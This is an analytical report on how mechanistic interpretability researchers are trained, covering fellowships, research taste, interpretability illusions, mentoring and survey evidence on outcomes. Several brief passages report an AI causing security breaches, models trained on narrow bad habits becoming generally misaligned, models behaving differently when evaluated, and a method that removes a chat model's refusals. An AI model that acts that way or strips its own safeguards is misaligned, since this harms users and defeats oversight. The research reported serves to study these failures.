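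Researchers with years of experience helped found two of the larger organisations. Tom McGrath, who had worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, co-founded the start-up Goodfire. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher from MIT, founded the non-profit Transluce. Both organisations therefore gave experienced people somewhere else to work before they brought anyone new into the field.

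OpenAI's interest in Goodfire suggests how valuable such people are to a company that needs them urgently. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders spoke to Goodfire several times and explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, the same outlet reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field drew the wrong conclusion from the early study of image models.

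OpenAI considered paying billions for a company that employed one of its former researchers. It also found a way to get access to the expertise that was cheaper than an acquisition. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that Goodfire, Transluce, Apollo and the evaluation group METR would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

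$5 billion would cover stipends and computing for nearly 40,000 fellows at the Anthropic programme's rates. Nobody could supervise that many, which may be why a company that needed answers quickly considered buying an existing team. But an acquisition only moves researchers between employers. If late funding went mostly to bidding for the same few hundred people, their salaries would grow much faster than the field.

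### Beginners and future leaders

The fellowships are the routes most open to beginners, though most fellows already have technical experience. In winter 2023–24, 28% of MATS fellows had or were studying for a doctorate, and another 30% had or were studying for a master's degree. MATS described its ideal applicant as someone who had done technical research at postgraduate level, but it encouraged others to apply, and some mentors accepted engineering experience instead. Anthropic's fellowship has lower formal requirements, but it too has taken physicists, mathematicians and security specialists. The labs' permanent teams and the start-ups mostly want people who can already do research, and a fellowship is now a common way to demonstrate that ability.

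Some of a fellowship's value may come from that proof. In an opt-in survey of MATS alumni in 2025, the most common answer, given by 32 people, was that the programme had improved their research or technical skill. But 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. People could give several answers, and the survey attracted the more successful alumni, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, if a programme partly helps employers recognise people who were already good, doubling its size would not double the amount of skill in the field.

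All the older routes have produced people who now lead teams. Nanda came through a lab, Hobbhahn through MATS, and Bau and Tegmark through universities. The Anthropic fellowship is less than two years old, so it is too early to expect team leaders from it. MATS reported in mid-2026 that about 10% of its 527 alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups, but most of these start-ups work on subjects other than mechanistic interpretability, and founding one does not necessarily open a line of research that others follow.

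Newcomers also may not become leaders at the same rate as their predecessors. Nanda was promoted when a small team lost its lead and he was one of the few people available with any experience. Someone who enters the field in 2026 will have better tutorials and many more possible mentors than he had, but hundreds of colleagues will have entered before them.

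## Which skills are written down, and which are not?

People who joined the field in 2021 learned much of it from colleagues because there were few other sources. A newcomer today can read about most of the standard techniques and download code that runs them, but much less has been written about how to decide what to do with them.

### What a newcomer can learn alone

In ARENA's tutorials, newcomers build a small transformer from scratch, then practise inspecting and patching its activations and using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Free software libraries do much of the awkward engineering. TransformerLens works best on models of up to about nine billion parameters, while nnsight handles larger ones. nnsight's developers also host some very large models so that users don't need their own hardware. Google, Meta and Alibaba have released models whose weights anyone can study, and ready-made SAEs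 exist for some of them.

Neel Nanda produced a good deal of the teaching material, including reading lists, a glossary, walkthroughs of papers and videos of him doing research. He was making resources to help build the field when AXRP interviewed him around the beginning of 2023. In an early guide, Nanda and Smith wrote that most people wildly overestimate the core skills they need. In September 2025 Nanda still thought the field was "unusually easy" to learn alone, because it has plenty of teaching material, experiments are short, and many need only modest computing power.

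Nanda told newcomers to spend at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics. By the end they should be able to code four techniques on a small model, consulting documentation as needed: activation patching, probes, SAEs (using one, not training one), and looking up the text that most strongly activates a neuron. He set the limit because he had seen academics spend months reading papers before writing any code, and he thought newcomers would learn the rest faster by doing research.

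He wrote down some one-sentence tips of the kind a colleague might mention over lunch. He advises researchers to leave out the first token of a prompt when they average activations, because its activations are often abnormally large. He also suggests trying many strengths when steering a model, since the results vary a lot. He warns that a model may perform only slightly worse when a prompt has the wrong chat formatting, so the mistake can spoil an experiment without anyone noticing. Before he wrote them down, these tips were what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, like the Russian physicists' trick with the greased thread.

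Papers are a less reliable way to learn than tutorials. Nanda guesses that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough, and he is sure that at least one of his own recent papers is substantially false. Newcomers cannot easily tell which papers to trust. Papers also leave out much of the work, usually including the questions that researchers considered and dropped. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that exploration, the stage when researchers are still looking for the right question, often takes up more than half of an interpretability project.

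### Skills in order of feedback

Nanda sorts research skills by how long it takes researchers to find out whether they used them well. The delays in this table come from his interview with 80,000 Hours, and the last column is a rough summary of the teaching material.

| Skill | Feedback arrives in | What a newcomer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and running code | Minutes or hours | Exercises with tests and solutions |
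| Understanding the concepts | Hours | Glossaries, surveys, papers |
| Designing an experiment | Days to weeks | Good examples, lists of common mistakes |
| Choosing a direction within a project | Weeks, perhaps months | Rules of thumb |
| Choosing a project | Months | Lists of open problems, exercises in judgment |

Someone who runs five experiments a day finds out more than a thousand times a year whether their code worked. If they finish a project every four months, they find out three times a year whether they chose a good one. After five years they will have 15 such results, some of them due to luck.

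The same shortage of feedback probably explains why the written advice gets vaguer towards the bottom of the table, since experts have small samples too. Nanda had supervised more than 20 papers when he wrote his guides to research in 2025, which is a lot for this field but not much to base general rules on. He admitted that he did not know how to teach even experiment design, which is only halfway down the table, except through experience. He suggested studying the experiments in papers one admires and asking what made them clever.

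The order is imperfect because some quick skills contain slow ones. A researcher can usually read a graph in minutes, but noticing that the graph does not support the claim underneath it may take years of practice. Nanda lists this among the slow skills.

He therefore advises beginners to learn the quick skills first and not worry about research taste for a while. They can rely on a mentor's taste or choose an unambitious project, such as a small extension of a published paper. This is sensible for an individual, but not everyone in the field can follow it, because some researchers need to have the taste that beginners rely on.

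### What research taste consists of

Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) defines research taste roughly as the ability to choose good problems. Nanda uses the term more broadly, for the judgment behind any open-ended decision in a project, including which odd result to pursue, which experiment would convince a sceptic, and what to leave out of a paper. He divides it into four ingredients.

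- Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or that an explanation is too neat. It develops slowly, through repeated exposure and feedback.
- A conceptual framework is an understanding of how transformers work, what earlier research found, and what each technique can and cannot show. It allows a researcher to explain a hunch, or to overrule it.
- The strategic picture covers which problems matter, what people have already tried, and what would count as a new contribution.
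- Conviction keeps a researcher going when experiments fail. Nanda warns that people usually become confident in their ideas well before their ideas are any good.

Nanda thinks people can learn two parts of taste, the conceptual framework and the strategic picture, fairly well by reading and talking to experts. He thinks a third part, conviction, is largely a matter of personality. That leaves intuition as the part most likely to be tacit in the strong sense, meaning that even the person who has it could not write it down.

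Researchers could write down their strategic thinking but often don't. Preetum Nakkiran, one of the researchers whose replies Olah collected, recommended asking everyone about their big-picture goals, because papers almost never include them. A funder could fill some of this gap cheaply by paying senior researchers to write down why they work on what they do and what they have given up on.

Nanda compares a researcher developing intuition to a neural network in training. The network starts with poor settings and needs a lot of varied, good-quality data, but research supplies very little. Researchers can find more data, for example in papers, although these are a biased sample because failed ideas are seldom published. They can also learn more from each case by writing down a prediction, comparing it with what happened, and working out why it was wrong. Nanda also warns that taste from another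 discipline often transfers badly and may bring unhelpful habits, which matters for anyone hoping to expand the field by recruiting experienced physicists.

Olah gave much the same explanation four years earlier. Testing a research idea properly often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback only a few times a year. His exercises replace this with feedback that is much more frequent but less reliable. He suggests listing ideas, asking a respected mentor to score each from 1 to 10, and discussing disagreements. Researchers can also ask colleagues how they choose problems, read the history of science to see why some people pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored, and try to state the best case for a rival school's view of what matters.

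Another exercise for researchers is to watch what happens when someone else tries an idea they also had. Olah points out that somebody who brainstorms regularly will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they pursue, so this feedback takes no extra work, though it can be painful. There should also be more of it as the field grows. A researcher with a dozen colleagues in 2020 might have waited years to see an idea tested, but with several hundred, someone is quite likely to try it within months. So although growth lowers the average level of experience in the field, it may also help each newcomer gain experience a little faster.

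There is little evidence that the exercises work. Olah called his article a rough note, and thought some of them had helped him and a few people he had managed. He also warned against trying to pick the perfect problem before doing any research. He suggested helping with someone else's project instead, which again depends on a more experienced researcher having one.

### One decision that a guide cannot settle

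In the study of unfamiliar names, Ferrando and colleagues found weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama than in the smaller Gemma. A newcomer who repeated the study, got the same result and had two weeks left would have to decide whether to try to find out why the effects are weaker.

Written advice will be enough for their first day. They should check the chat formatting of each model and try a range of steering strengths, because a mistake in either could weaken the effect. If the effect stays weak, there are several possible explanations. The SAEs for the larger models might be worse, or might spread one signal over many latents. Whether a larger model answers might depend on several signals, so changing one would matter less. Or its developers might have trained it to decline questions in some other way. Each explanation could take a week to investigate.

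Nanda's general advice is to take unexplained anomalies seriously, but he also says that a common mistake is to find one random anomaly and zoom in on it. He suggests that someone who has learned nothing new in five hours should probably try another approach, and that after two days they should seriously consider doing something else. These time limits are useful, but applying them requires a newcomer to tell the difference between learning something and just producing more graphs.

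One experienced researcher might say that SAE results are often weaker on larger models and that the newcomer should move on. Another might say that this is the most interesting part of the study, because safety depends mainly on large models. The newcomer will find out whether they chose well only after two weeks of work, and they won't learn how the other choice would have turned out.

Small differences in judgment add up over a project. Suppose a project involves four judgment calls, and one bad choice is enough to make it fail. A researcher who chooses well 80% of the time would succeed in 41% of projects (0.8⁴), while one who chooses well 60% of the time would succeed in only 13%. Real projects are less strict because people can reverse bad choices, but a modest advantage in taste could still look like a large difference in talent.

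### From suspicion to published test

Experts' unwritten caution sometimes becomes a check that anyone can run. The field's best examples involve interpretability illusions, in which a method gives a convincing but wrong explanation of how a model works.

One such illusion can arise when researchers label neurons. A researcher collects the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly and names whatever they have in common. Researchers already had reason to be wary of this method, because a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) by examining the same neurons in BERT, an early Google language model, with four different collections of text. On any one collection, a neuron could seem to stand for a single simple concept. Across all four, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron,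 according to the summary in *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023).

The sentences that most strongly activate a BERT neuron depend partly on which dataset the researcher searches. Each dataset covers only a narrow slice of the sentences people could write, and BERT represents different datasets differently enough for a simple classifier to tell them apart. The remedy, testing a neuron's label on several datasets, is easy to write down. Within two years it was in the survey literature, where a newcomer could find it without knowing anyone in the field.

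Labels were still hard to trust. In 2023 OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. An audit found that even the descriptions GPT-4 had rated most highly were far from faithful to what the neurons did.

The other illusion is subtler, because it affects an intervention, and interventions are supposed to be the safeguard against mere correlations. Ordinary activation patching copies in all of a component's activations from another run. Researchers who want to locate a feature more precisely can copy only the part that lies along one direction v, where v has length 1. If a and b are the activations in the two runs, the patched activation is

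b′ = b + (v·a − v·b)v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the model's answer can change as expected even when v is not where the model stores the feature.

A toy model with three neurons shows why. The model takes in a number x, which is either 1 or −1, and should output the same number. Its neurons have the values (x, x, 0), and the output is the first value plus twice the third. The output therefore comes entirely from the first neuron. The second neuron also holds x, but the output doesn't use it. The third could affect the output, but its value is always 0.

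Patching from a run with x = −1 into a run with x = 1, along the direction that combines the second and third neurons equally, changes the activations from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, −1). The output becomes 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, the same as if the first neuron had been patched, even though the first neuron has not changed. The patch used the difference between the two runs in the second neuron, the idle copy, to activate the third neuron, a pathway that the model never uses.

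The same thing happened in a real language model. The researchers gave it unfinished sentences, such as one in which Lisa and Max visit a park and Max hands a flower to somebody the model has to name. To answer "Lisa", the model keeps track of which name appeared twice. An automated search found a direction in one layer of neurons that seemed to carry information about the repeated name's position, although earlier research had found that this layer hardly mattered for the task. Replacing the whole layer's activations slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, but replacing only the part along that direction weakened the preference, and this change was about three times as large.

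The researchers then ran the search on a layer with random weights. The search still found a direction that worked, although the layer could not have learned anything about names. Part of the skill was recognising that an existing check applied to the new method. Computer vision researchers had used a similar control in 2018 to show that some popular methods for highlighting important pixels gave much the same results whether or not the network had been trained.

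Earlier, in 2023, another group had found that they could change a fact in a language model by editing weights where the fact did not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so a dormant pathway could explain that result too. They also gave an example of patching that worked, using a direction in the main stream of activations that passes between layers. They confirmed that this direction acted through the components already known to use the repeated name's position.

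Makelov and Lange did this work as MATS fellows in the summer of 2023, with Nanda as co-author. They first described it in a forum post and published the paper in November. Two fellows helped expose a trap that established researchers had missed, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train people quickly, but it doesn't show what the fellows could have done without Nanda.

Not all experts accepted the diagnosis. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the original paper's definition, so the test might reject good explanations too. Atticus Geiger, who had helped develop the search method under criticism, co-wrote the reply. He also co-wrote the peer-reviewed version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues,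 2024).

A newcomer can now read that a patch along one direction needs further evidence, such as a comparison with patching the whole component. But the researchers who know the method best still disagreed about what counts as an illusion. They were arguing about what the community should accept as an explanation, which is close to what Collins called collective tacit knowledge. Newcomers probably learn this better by joining such arguments than by reading a checklist.

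### Knowledge inside the labs

Some skills are hard for outsiders to learn because they are secret or require equipment outsiders lack, not because they are hard to put into words. Nanda gave 80,000 Hours a fairly detailed account of what his team learned from trying to get interpretability methods into Google's products.

A method has to solve a problem that the people responsible for the model care about, and it must not make the model worse at other things. Academic papers often neglect the second requirement. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 99% of harmful prompts but also flags 1% of harmless ones. No company would use this monitor, because it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every harmful prompt it caught, yet a paper could truthfully report that it is 99% accurate.

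Running costs matter too, and so does the work of building the method into the product, which Nanda thinks people often forget. He gives the example of Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one SAE latent. Suppose Google wanted a "Golden Rule Gemini" that amplified the concept of being ethical instead. The arithmetic is the same x + αd as in the study of unfamiliar names and takes very little compute. But engineers would have to insert it into highly optimised code that many other teams depend on, and each team would want to know whether the change might break something. A separate classifier that only reads the model's output would meet less resistance, even if it were less elegant.

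Outsiders can now read this advice, but they cannot easily act on it. Some of the evaluations that matter inside Google are not public, so an outside researcher may not know which tests a method has to pass. This is secrecy, and a company could choose to end it. In November 2026, OpenAI decided to let four outside organisations examine its models from the inside, which shows that companies can give outsiders access quickly when they want to. Nanda advises outsiders to talk to a lab's staff throughout a project, preferably junior ones who have time to reply.

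Engineering in a very large codebase takes practice that few places can offer. Hundreds of people may have written the code, and nobody can remember all of it, so engineers have to judge when to study someone else's code and when to use it without knowing how it works. Nanda says this is much harder to learn outside a big technology company, though independent researchers can often manage with short, messy programs in a notebook. Training large models adds another difficulty, because a mistake may make the model perform badly without producing an error message.

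These skills are scarce among interpretability researchers but not in the wider software industry. Google DeepMind's safety team recently set up a small engineering group to speed up everyone's research, and Nanda said that a good engineer could have a large impact there while knowing almost nothing about machine learning. Funding that arrives late could therefore buy this expertise from outside the field, provided that the labs gave the recruits access, but it could not buy a sense of which experiments to run.

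### Is taste more than experience or status?

Nanda thinks people learn most of their "taste" from experience, although talent helps. This partly supports the sceptical view that taste is just time spent in the field. If that view were right, years in the field would predict good judgment about as well as anything else could, and a funder could simply count them. But Olah and Nanda both think that how people go about learning affects how fast they learn. That is plausible, but neither has published measurements to support it.

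The suspicion that taste is really status is harder to dismiss. When a famous researcher backs an idea, talented people work on it, funders pay for it, and reviewers may give it the benefit of the doubt. This makes the idea more likely to succeed whether or not the researcher's judgment was good. The problem is particularly acute when judging agenda-setters, who prove themselves by attracting followers. People can also follow in the wrong direction. Nanda now regards much of the incremental research on SAEs, including some of his own, as a fad.

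Some people who replied to *Research Taste Exercises* distrusted senior judgment. The machine learning researcher Christian Szegedy said that he made most of his errors when he listened to mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas everybody called useless. Sergey Gorbunov advised junior researchers not to listen to established ones at all, but admitted that this advice could be a reason to ignore his own. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's point but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

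Peer review would not settle the matter either. Nanda points to an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which a second committee would have rejected half of the papers the first chose to highlight. MATS mentors' ratings are too crude to settle it.

A better test would ask people to predict results before they know them. Organisers could collect 200 project proposals whose outcomes are known but unpublished, including plenty of failures, and remove the names. They would decide in advance what counts as success, for example that an independent team could reproduce the main finding. Senior researchers, recent fellows and outsiders who had read the same papers would then give each proposal a probability of success, p. The organisers would score them with

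score = average of (p − o)²

where o is 1 if the project succeeded and 0 if it failed, so a lower score is better. If 30% of the projects succeeded, someone who answered 30% every time would score 0.21. People with taste should do clearly better than that.

Comparing the groups would help separate the explanations. If senior researchers beat well-read outsiders, the senior researchers know something that is not in the papers. If fellows with a good checklist did as well as the senior researchers, much of that knowledge could be written down. If separate judges who could see the names favoured famous researchers' proposals more than the results justified, status would be distorting their judgment. AI systems could take the same test.

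Nobody seems to have published a test like this for interpretability researchers. It would also be biased toward safe, dull projects, because their outcomes are easier to predict than those of important ones. To correct for this, the judges would need to estimate how much each result would matter as well as whether the project would work, and someone would have to check the estimates of importance several years later. Testing predictions about whether projects work could begin much sooner, since MATS alone has supported hundreds of projects and presumably knows about many that failed.

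## How quickly can a newcomer do useful research?

Nobody seems to have measured how long people take to become good interpretability researchers. The evidence is indirect, mainly newcomers' papers, their later jobs and their answers to MATS surveys. There is a fair amount of evidence about project researchers but very little about agenda-setters.

### A first paper within months

Some of the fastest results come from Neel Nanda's group at MATS. In *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (Nanda, 2025), a call for applicants, he reported that five of his eight fellows in summer 2025 had almost no previous experience of mechanistic interpretability. By halfway through the programme, some of the five had helped explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing buggy code, starts to behave badly in general.

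The eight fellows worked in pairs on four projects, which MATS (2025) listed at the end of the summer. At least three led to papers at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, according to ML Anthology's publication list *Nanda, Neel*.

- Anna Soligo and Ed Turner studied emergent misalignment. They found evidence that models learn to be bad in general because this is a more stable and efficient solution than learning to be bad at one task.
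- Tim Hua and Andrew Qin built two models that behaved differently when they were under evaluation. They then steered the models' activations to make them act as they would in ordinary use.
- Uzay Macar and Paul Bogdan looked for the key sentences in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

Nanda did not say which five of the eight fellows were newcomers. Only three had more experience, so at least three of the six people who wrote these papers must have been new to the field.

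Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, or 15 to 18 hours over a programme of 10 to 12 weeks. He describes his main role as lending fellows his research taste. He helps them choose a problem, recognise a dead end, design a clean experiment and think of other explanations for their results. He told 80,000 Hours that he often does not read their code. Each of the three papers also has a fourth author, who may have helped. The fellows did most of the work while someone else supplied much of the judgment, so the papers are good evidence that newcomers can become project researchers quickly.

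"Within months" needs some qualification. The group Nanda recruited through his call started a part-time online course on 29 September 2025 and finished the main programme on 27 March 2026. Many fellows then stay for another 3 to 12 months to finish the paper. Most also had technical experience already and were new only to interpretability. His four most recent cohorts contained 33 people, including nine current or recent doctoral students in machine learning, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders, but also seven undergraduates.

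Most MATS fellows take longer to publish. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* has a table of figures for several cohorts. The table combines fellows who left after the main programme with those who took an extension, and the times for three cohorts are estimated from the cohorts' dates.

| Cohort | Approximate time to publish | Fellows tracked | At least one publication |
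|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 2.5 years | 51 | 65% |
| Summer 2024 | 2 years | 75 | 76% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 1.5 years | 73 | 77% |
| Summer 2025 | 1 year | 96 | 59% |
| Early 2026 | 6 months | 87 | 14% |

Each row of the table covers different people, working across all of MATS's subjects, so it is only a rough guide to how long one person takes to publish. It suggests that a funder can expect to wait about a year before most of a cohort has published anything. Roughly a quarter to a third may still have published nothing after two years.

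When MATS asked fellows from winter 2023–24 about their four-month extension, they similarly felt, in general, that they had only begun to build momentum in the first ten weeks and were far from having publishable results. About 75% of the 36 people on the extension eventually published something, counting blog posts and code. Either 57% or about 43% of the 36 published a peer-reviewed paper, because MATS describes its 57% figure in one place as a share of the whole group and in another as a share of those who had published anything.

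### Becoming independent

Careers are a crude measure of independence, but someone who leads a research team or mentors others can probably choose and check a project alone.

Nanda finished his undergraduate degree in 2020, spent a year on three internships at AI safety labs, and then became roughly the fourth member of Anthropic's interpretability team. In August 2025 he wrote that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in the past three years, so he must have begun mentoring about a year after he entered the field. He was leading a team at Google DeepMind within a few years.

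This is impressively fast, but he had already done a year of research before he started on interpretability, which he then learned alongside Chris Olah. Funding year-long internships for a thousand people would not let each of them work alongside one of the field's founders.

Joseph Bloom is a more recent example. Nanda mentored him at MATS in winter 2023–24, and MATS now lists him as head of model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. He was probably one of the two alumni whom Nanda described in August 2025 as leading teams there. If so, he went from starting MATS to leading a team in less than two years. Bloom also maintained the TransformerLens library at one time, so he may have learned most of what he knows outside MATS.

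Other careers that seem quick began well before MATS. Arthur Conmy leads the applied interpretability team at Google DeepMind and was mentoring MATS fellows by summer 2025. Josh Engels left a doctorate in interpretability a few years early because Nanda wanted to hire him. Both had already written several good interpretability papers when they became Nanda's fellows, though they said his mentoring still helped them a fair amount.

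In August 2025, seven of Nanda's roughly 50 trainees were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies. Two more led teams at the Institute, bringing the total to nine, or about 18%. The share who can work independently may be higher, since some of the 50 had only just finished and others may do good research elsewhere, or lower, since people at labs usually have a manager. Two to three years looks like a reasonable guess for a strong newcomer with a good mentor, but it is based on a handful of people whose careers went well.

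### Opening a line of research

Two results from Nanda's fellows had some influence on the field's research agenda. One group showed that deleting a single direction from a chat model's activations makes it stop refusing harmful requests. According to Nanda, this inspired projects at several leading labs, including a paper from Meta on how to prevent it. Another group wrote the first paper on transcoders, nine months before Anthropic's better-known papers on them. Transcoders are related to SAEs and approximate what a layer of the network computes.

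People still in training can therefore start a line of research that others follow. It is harder to know who deserves the credit, because Nanda says he helps fellows choose promising problems. Nobody has shown that the same fellows could find another such problem without him.

Nanda thinks doctorates are often a better environment than industry for learning to set a research agenda. Students can work on whatever they like, usually without much support, and being "thrown into the wilderness" forces them to work out what is worth doing. He also knows many people whom this made miserable. If he is right about the benefits, the best training for setting an agenda takes several years and depends on leaving people alone, so funders could do little to speed it up.

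### People who took longer or failed

MATS also followed up with people from the winter 2023–24 extension about five months after it ended, and 18 replied. Six were doing independent research, four were working towards doctorates and three had no job. Most fellows had hoped to join a leading AI lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. One person got a technical job at such a lab, though not in safety. At the end of the extension, many had worried about their technical readiness because top labs were asking for three to five years of engineering experience.

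Some alumni from earlier cohorts were discouraged as well. One told MATS in 2024 that they had been applying for AI safety jobs "for years" and had begun to doubt that they would make a difference. Another was a postdoctoral researcher working on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. A third left the programme feeling that they did not belong in the field.

These people did not necessarily lack skill. MATS acknowledges that there are more interested researchers than positions, and fellows from outside the United States often had trouble with visas. Some may already be competent project researchers for whom there is no job. If funding arrived late, organizations could hire them at once, which would be much faster than training beginners, provided they had kept up with the field.

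### What the surveys measured

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, most of whom had finished between about six months and two years earlier. Of the 72 who responded (46%), 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. "Independently" refers here to their employment, not to whether they could do good research without supervision.

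The 46% response rate leaves a lot of room for error. The 72 respondents came from a total of about 157 alumni, and 56 of them (78%) were still working on alignment. The true share would be 36% if every alumnus who did not reply had left the field, and 90% if they had all stayed. The real figure is probably nearer the top of this range than the bottom, but the survey data are not enough to estimate it more precisely.

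In the same survey, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong. 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but only 8% said MATS had made its quality "much higher". These answers are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and people who enjoyed the programme may overstate its effect.

The opt-in survey from the third quarter of 2025 received 123 replies from alumni of all cohorts. *Where do MATS alumni go?* gives no response rate, but MATS counted 446 fellows around that time, so perhaps 28% replied. Because the sample favours successful alumni, the analysis treats the results as an upper bound.

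Its text also contradicts its table. According to the text, professional connections and a stronger CV "dominate the list" of ways MATS helped, but better research or technical skill comes first in the table. The text is right only if one adds together the mentions of the CV, connections and mentors' references, which may count the same person three times.

The job figures in that analysis are harder to believe. According to its tables, about 80% of the 106 respondents worked at leading AI labs, including all 18 from the extension that followed the summer 2025 programme. But those 18 had barely begun the extension, which MATS said would last six months. Whoever coded the answers probably counted something broader than employment, such as having a mentor at a lab.

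The largest dataset covers nine fellowships, some of them in AI governance. Christopher Clay compiled it by hand from 647 public LinkedIn profiles for *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, and estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety. MATS gives the same figure for its own alumni. Clay called his estimate "directional" because he made it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment of which jobs counted. The profiles covered only a third to a half of all alumni. One reader pointed out that people who leave the field have less reason to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, which would make the 80% too high.

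Clay's data are more useful on how much training people do. About 11% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards and 12% had done one before. Among MATS fellows, the figures were 7% and 15%. These are probably underestimates, because people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles. So for a sizeable minority, three months was only part of their training.

### Selection or training?

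All of these outcomes could look good even if the programmes taught nothing. MATS turns away the great majority of its applicants, and the people it chooses might have written papers anyway. If someone compared accepted applicants with rejected ones a few years later, they would find

difference = T + (A₁ − A₀)

where T is what the training added, and A₁ and A₀ are the average abilities of the accepted and rejected applicants before it began. The surveys do not even provide this difference, because MATS did not survey the people it rejected.

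A few results hint that selection matters. In summer 2025, Nanda helped 8 to 10 people write papers after they had done only his short preliminary course and had not got into the main programme. Either a few weeks' training and some help were enough for them, or they were already good. Among MATS fellows from summer 2024, 94% of those who continued into the extension have a publication, compared with 62% of those who did not. The extra four to six months of work should help, but in at least one earlier round MATS accepted people for the extension partly on their mentors' endorsement and the quality of their research plans.

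MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 23 of Nanda's trainees also went through the general application process for summer 2026. Fourteen of them scored too low to pass its automated screen, but mentors still ranked eight of those 14 as people they might take, about the same proportion as among those who passed (five of nine). Nanda may have picked people with abilities that the screen missed, or taught them something it didn't measure. He may also have done some of the ranking himself.

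### How to find out

A lottery would distinguish between the two explanations. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. In a future round of the same size, mentors could fill 60 places as usual, and MATS could fill the other 60 by lottery from the 123 remaining candidates whom mentors were willing to take. This would need no extra places. The 60 winners and 63 losers would start with nearly the same average ability, so A₁ − A₀ would be close to zero.

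After one year and again after two, both groups would take the same test, in which they would choose an unanswered question, work on it for two weeks without a mentor, and submit a report to judges who did not know each person's group. Nanda's application task, in which people spend 12 to 20 hours on a problem of their choice, would be a good starting point for designing the test. MATS would have to pay everyone properly for their time, or the half that missed out would have little reason to take part.

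The smallest difference that the study could reliably detect would be about

2.8 × s × √(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of people in each group. With 60 in each, this is about half a standard deviation, so the study would catch a large benefit and might miss a modest one. Repeating the lottery for three cohorts would bring it down to 0.3. If only a fifth of the people worked on interpretability, one cohort would provide about 12 per group, which is too few to detect anything but an enormous effect. An answer specific to interpretability would take several years or need more than one programme to join in.

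Some applicants who don't get a place at MATS would find one at another fellowship, such as Anthropic's. The study would then compare MATS with the next best option instead of with no training, so the organisers should record how many months of mentoring each person received.

Mentors would lose less than they might think by leaving the choice to chance. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concluded that applications may help identify people unlikely to succeed, but that fine distinctions among the top fifth are "largely guesswork".

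A cheaper study comparing people who just passed the automated screen with people who just failed it would not work, because hardly anyone in either group would have received training. Passing the screen only allows someone to apply to mentors, and mentors ranked none of the 14 people who passed by the smallest margin.

### Is a first paper a good measure?

Papers are a popular measure because employers can read them. Nanda calls a paper a "portable credential" that counts wherever its author wrote it, and finishing one shows that somebody can run experiments and explain the results. But a paper written over three months under weekly supervision is weak evidence that someone can work independently. If the paper includes a clever comparison that rules out a simpler explanation, a reader cannot tell whether the fellow or the mentor thought of it. When two fellows share first authorship, the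 reader also cannot tell which of them did most of the work.

After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS proposed standardised evaluations by mentors. These could help if mentors recorded who suggested each important decision in a project, preferably when it was made. Mentors' current ratings are too crude to show this.

A second project is a better test, particularly if the researcher chose the question and no senior colleague reviewed the work before it was finished. The MATS extension partly meets these conditions because fellows see their mentors less often. At the end of the winter 2023–24 extension, roughly equal numbers of fellows felt their output had fallen short of, met and exceeded their goals. But most were still finishing projects they had begun with a mentor, so these results came too early to show whether they could find a good question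 alone.

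## How much does a mentor add, and how many people can one mentor train?

Suppose two newcomers repeat the study of unfamiliar names on a more recent model. They show their mentor a graph in which adding the "unknown" direction makes the model decline more questions, and they plan to spend the next two weeks extending the result to other kinds of name. The mentor asks what happens when they add a random direction of the same size. They skipped that comparison because it came out fine in the original study. If this model declines questions after any large change to its activations, the mentor has saved the pair about 160 hours of work.

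The newcomers had probably read about this check. But someone writing a tutorial hasn't seen the reader's graph, so the reader has to notice which of many possible mistakes applies to it. A mentor can look at the graph and point out the mistake before the newcomer runs more experiments that depend on it.

A mentor can also tell people when to stop working on a problem. Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* describes researchers who start on a problem more or less by chance and then find it hard to leave. It suggests they take a week or two, every year or two, to list the most promising alternatives and ask what they would choose if starting from scratch. A mentor who meets with a researcher every week can raise that question much more often, and has not spent months on the project.

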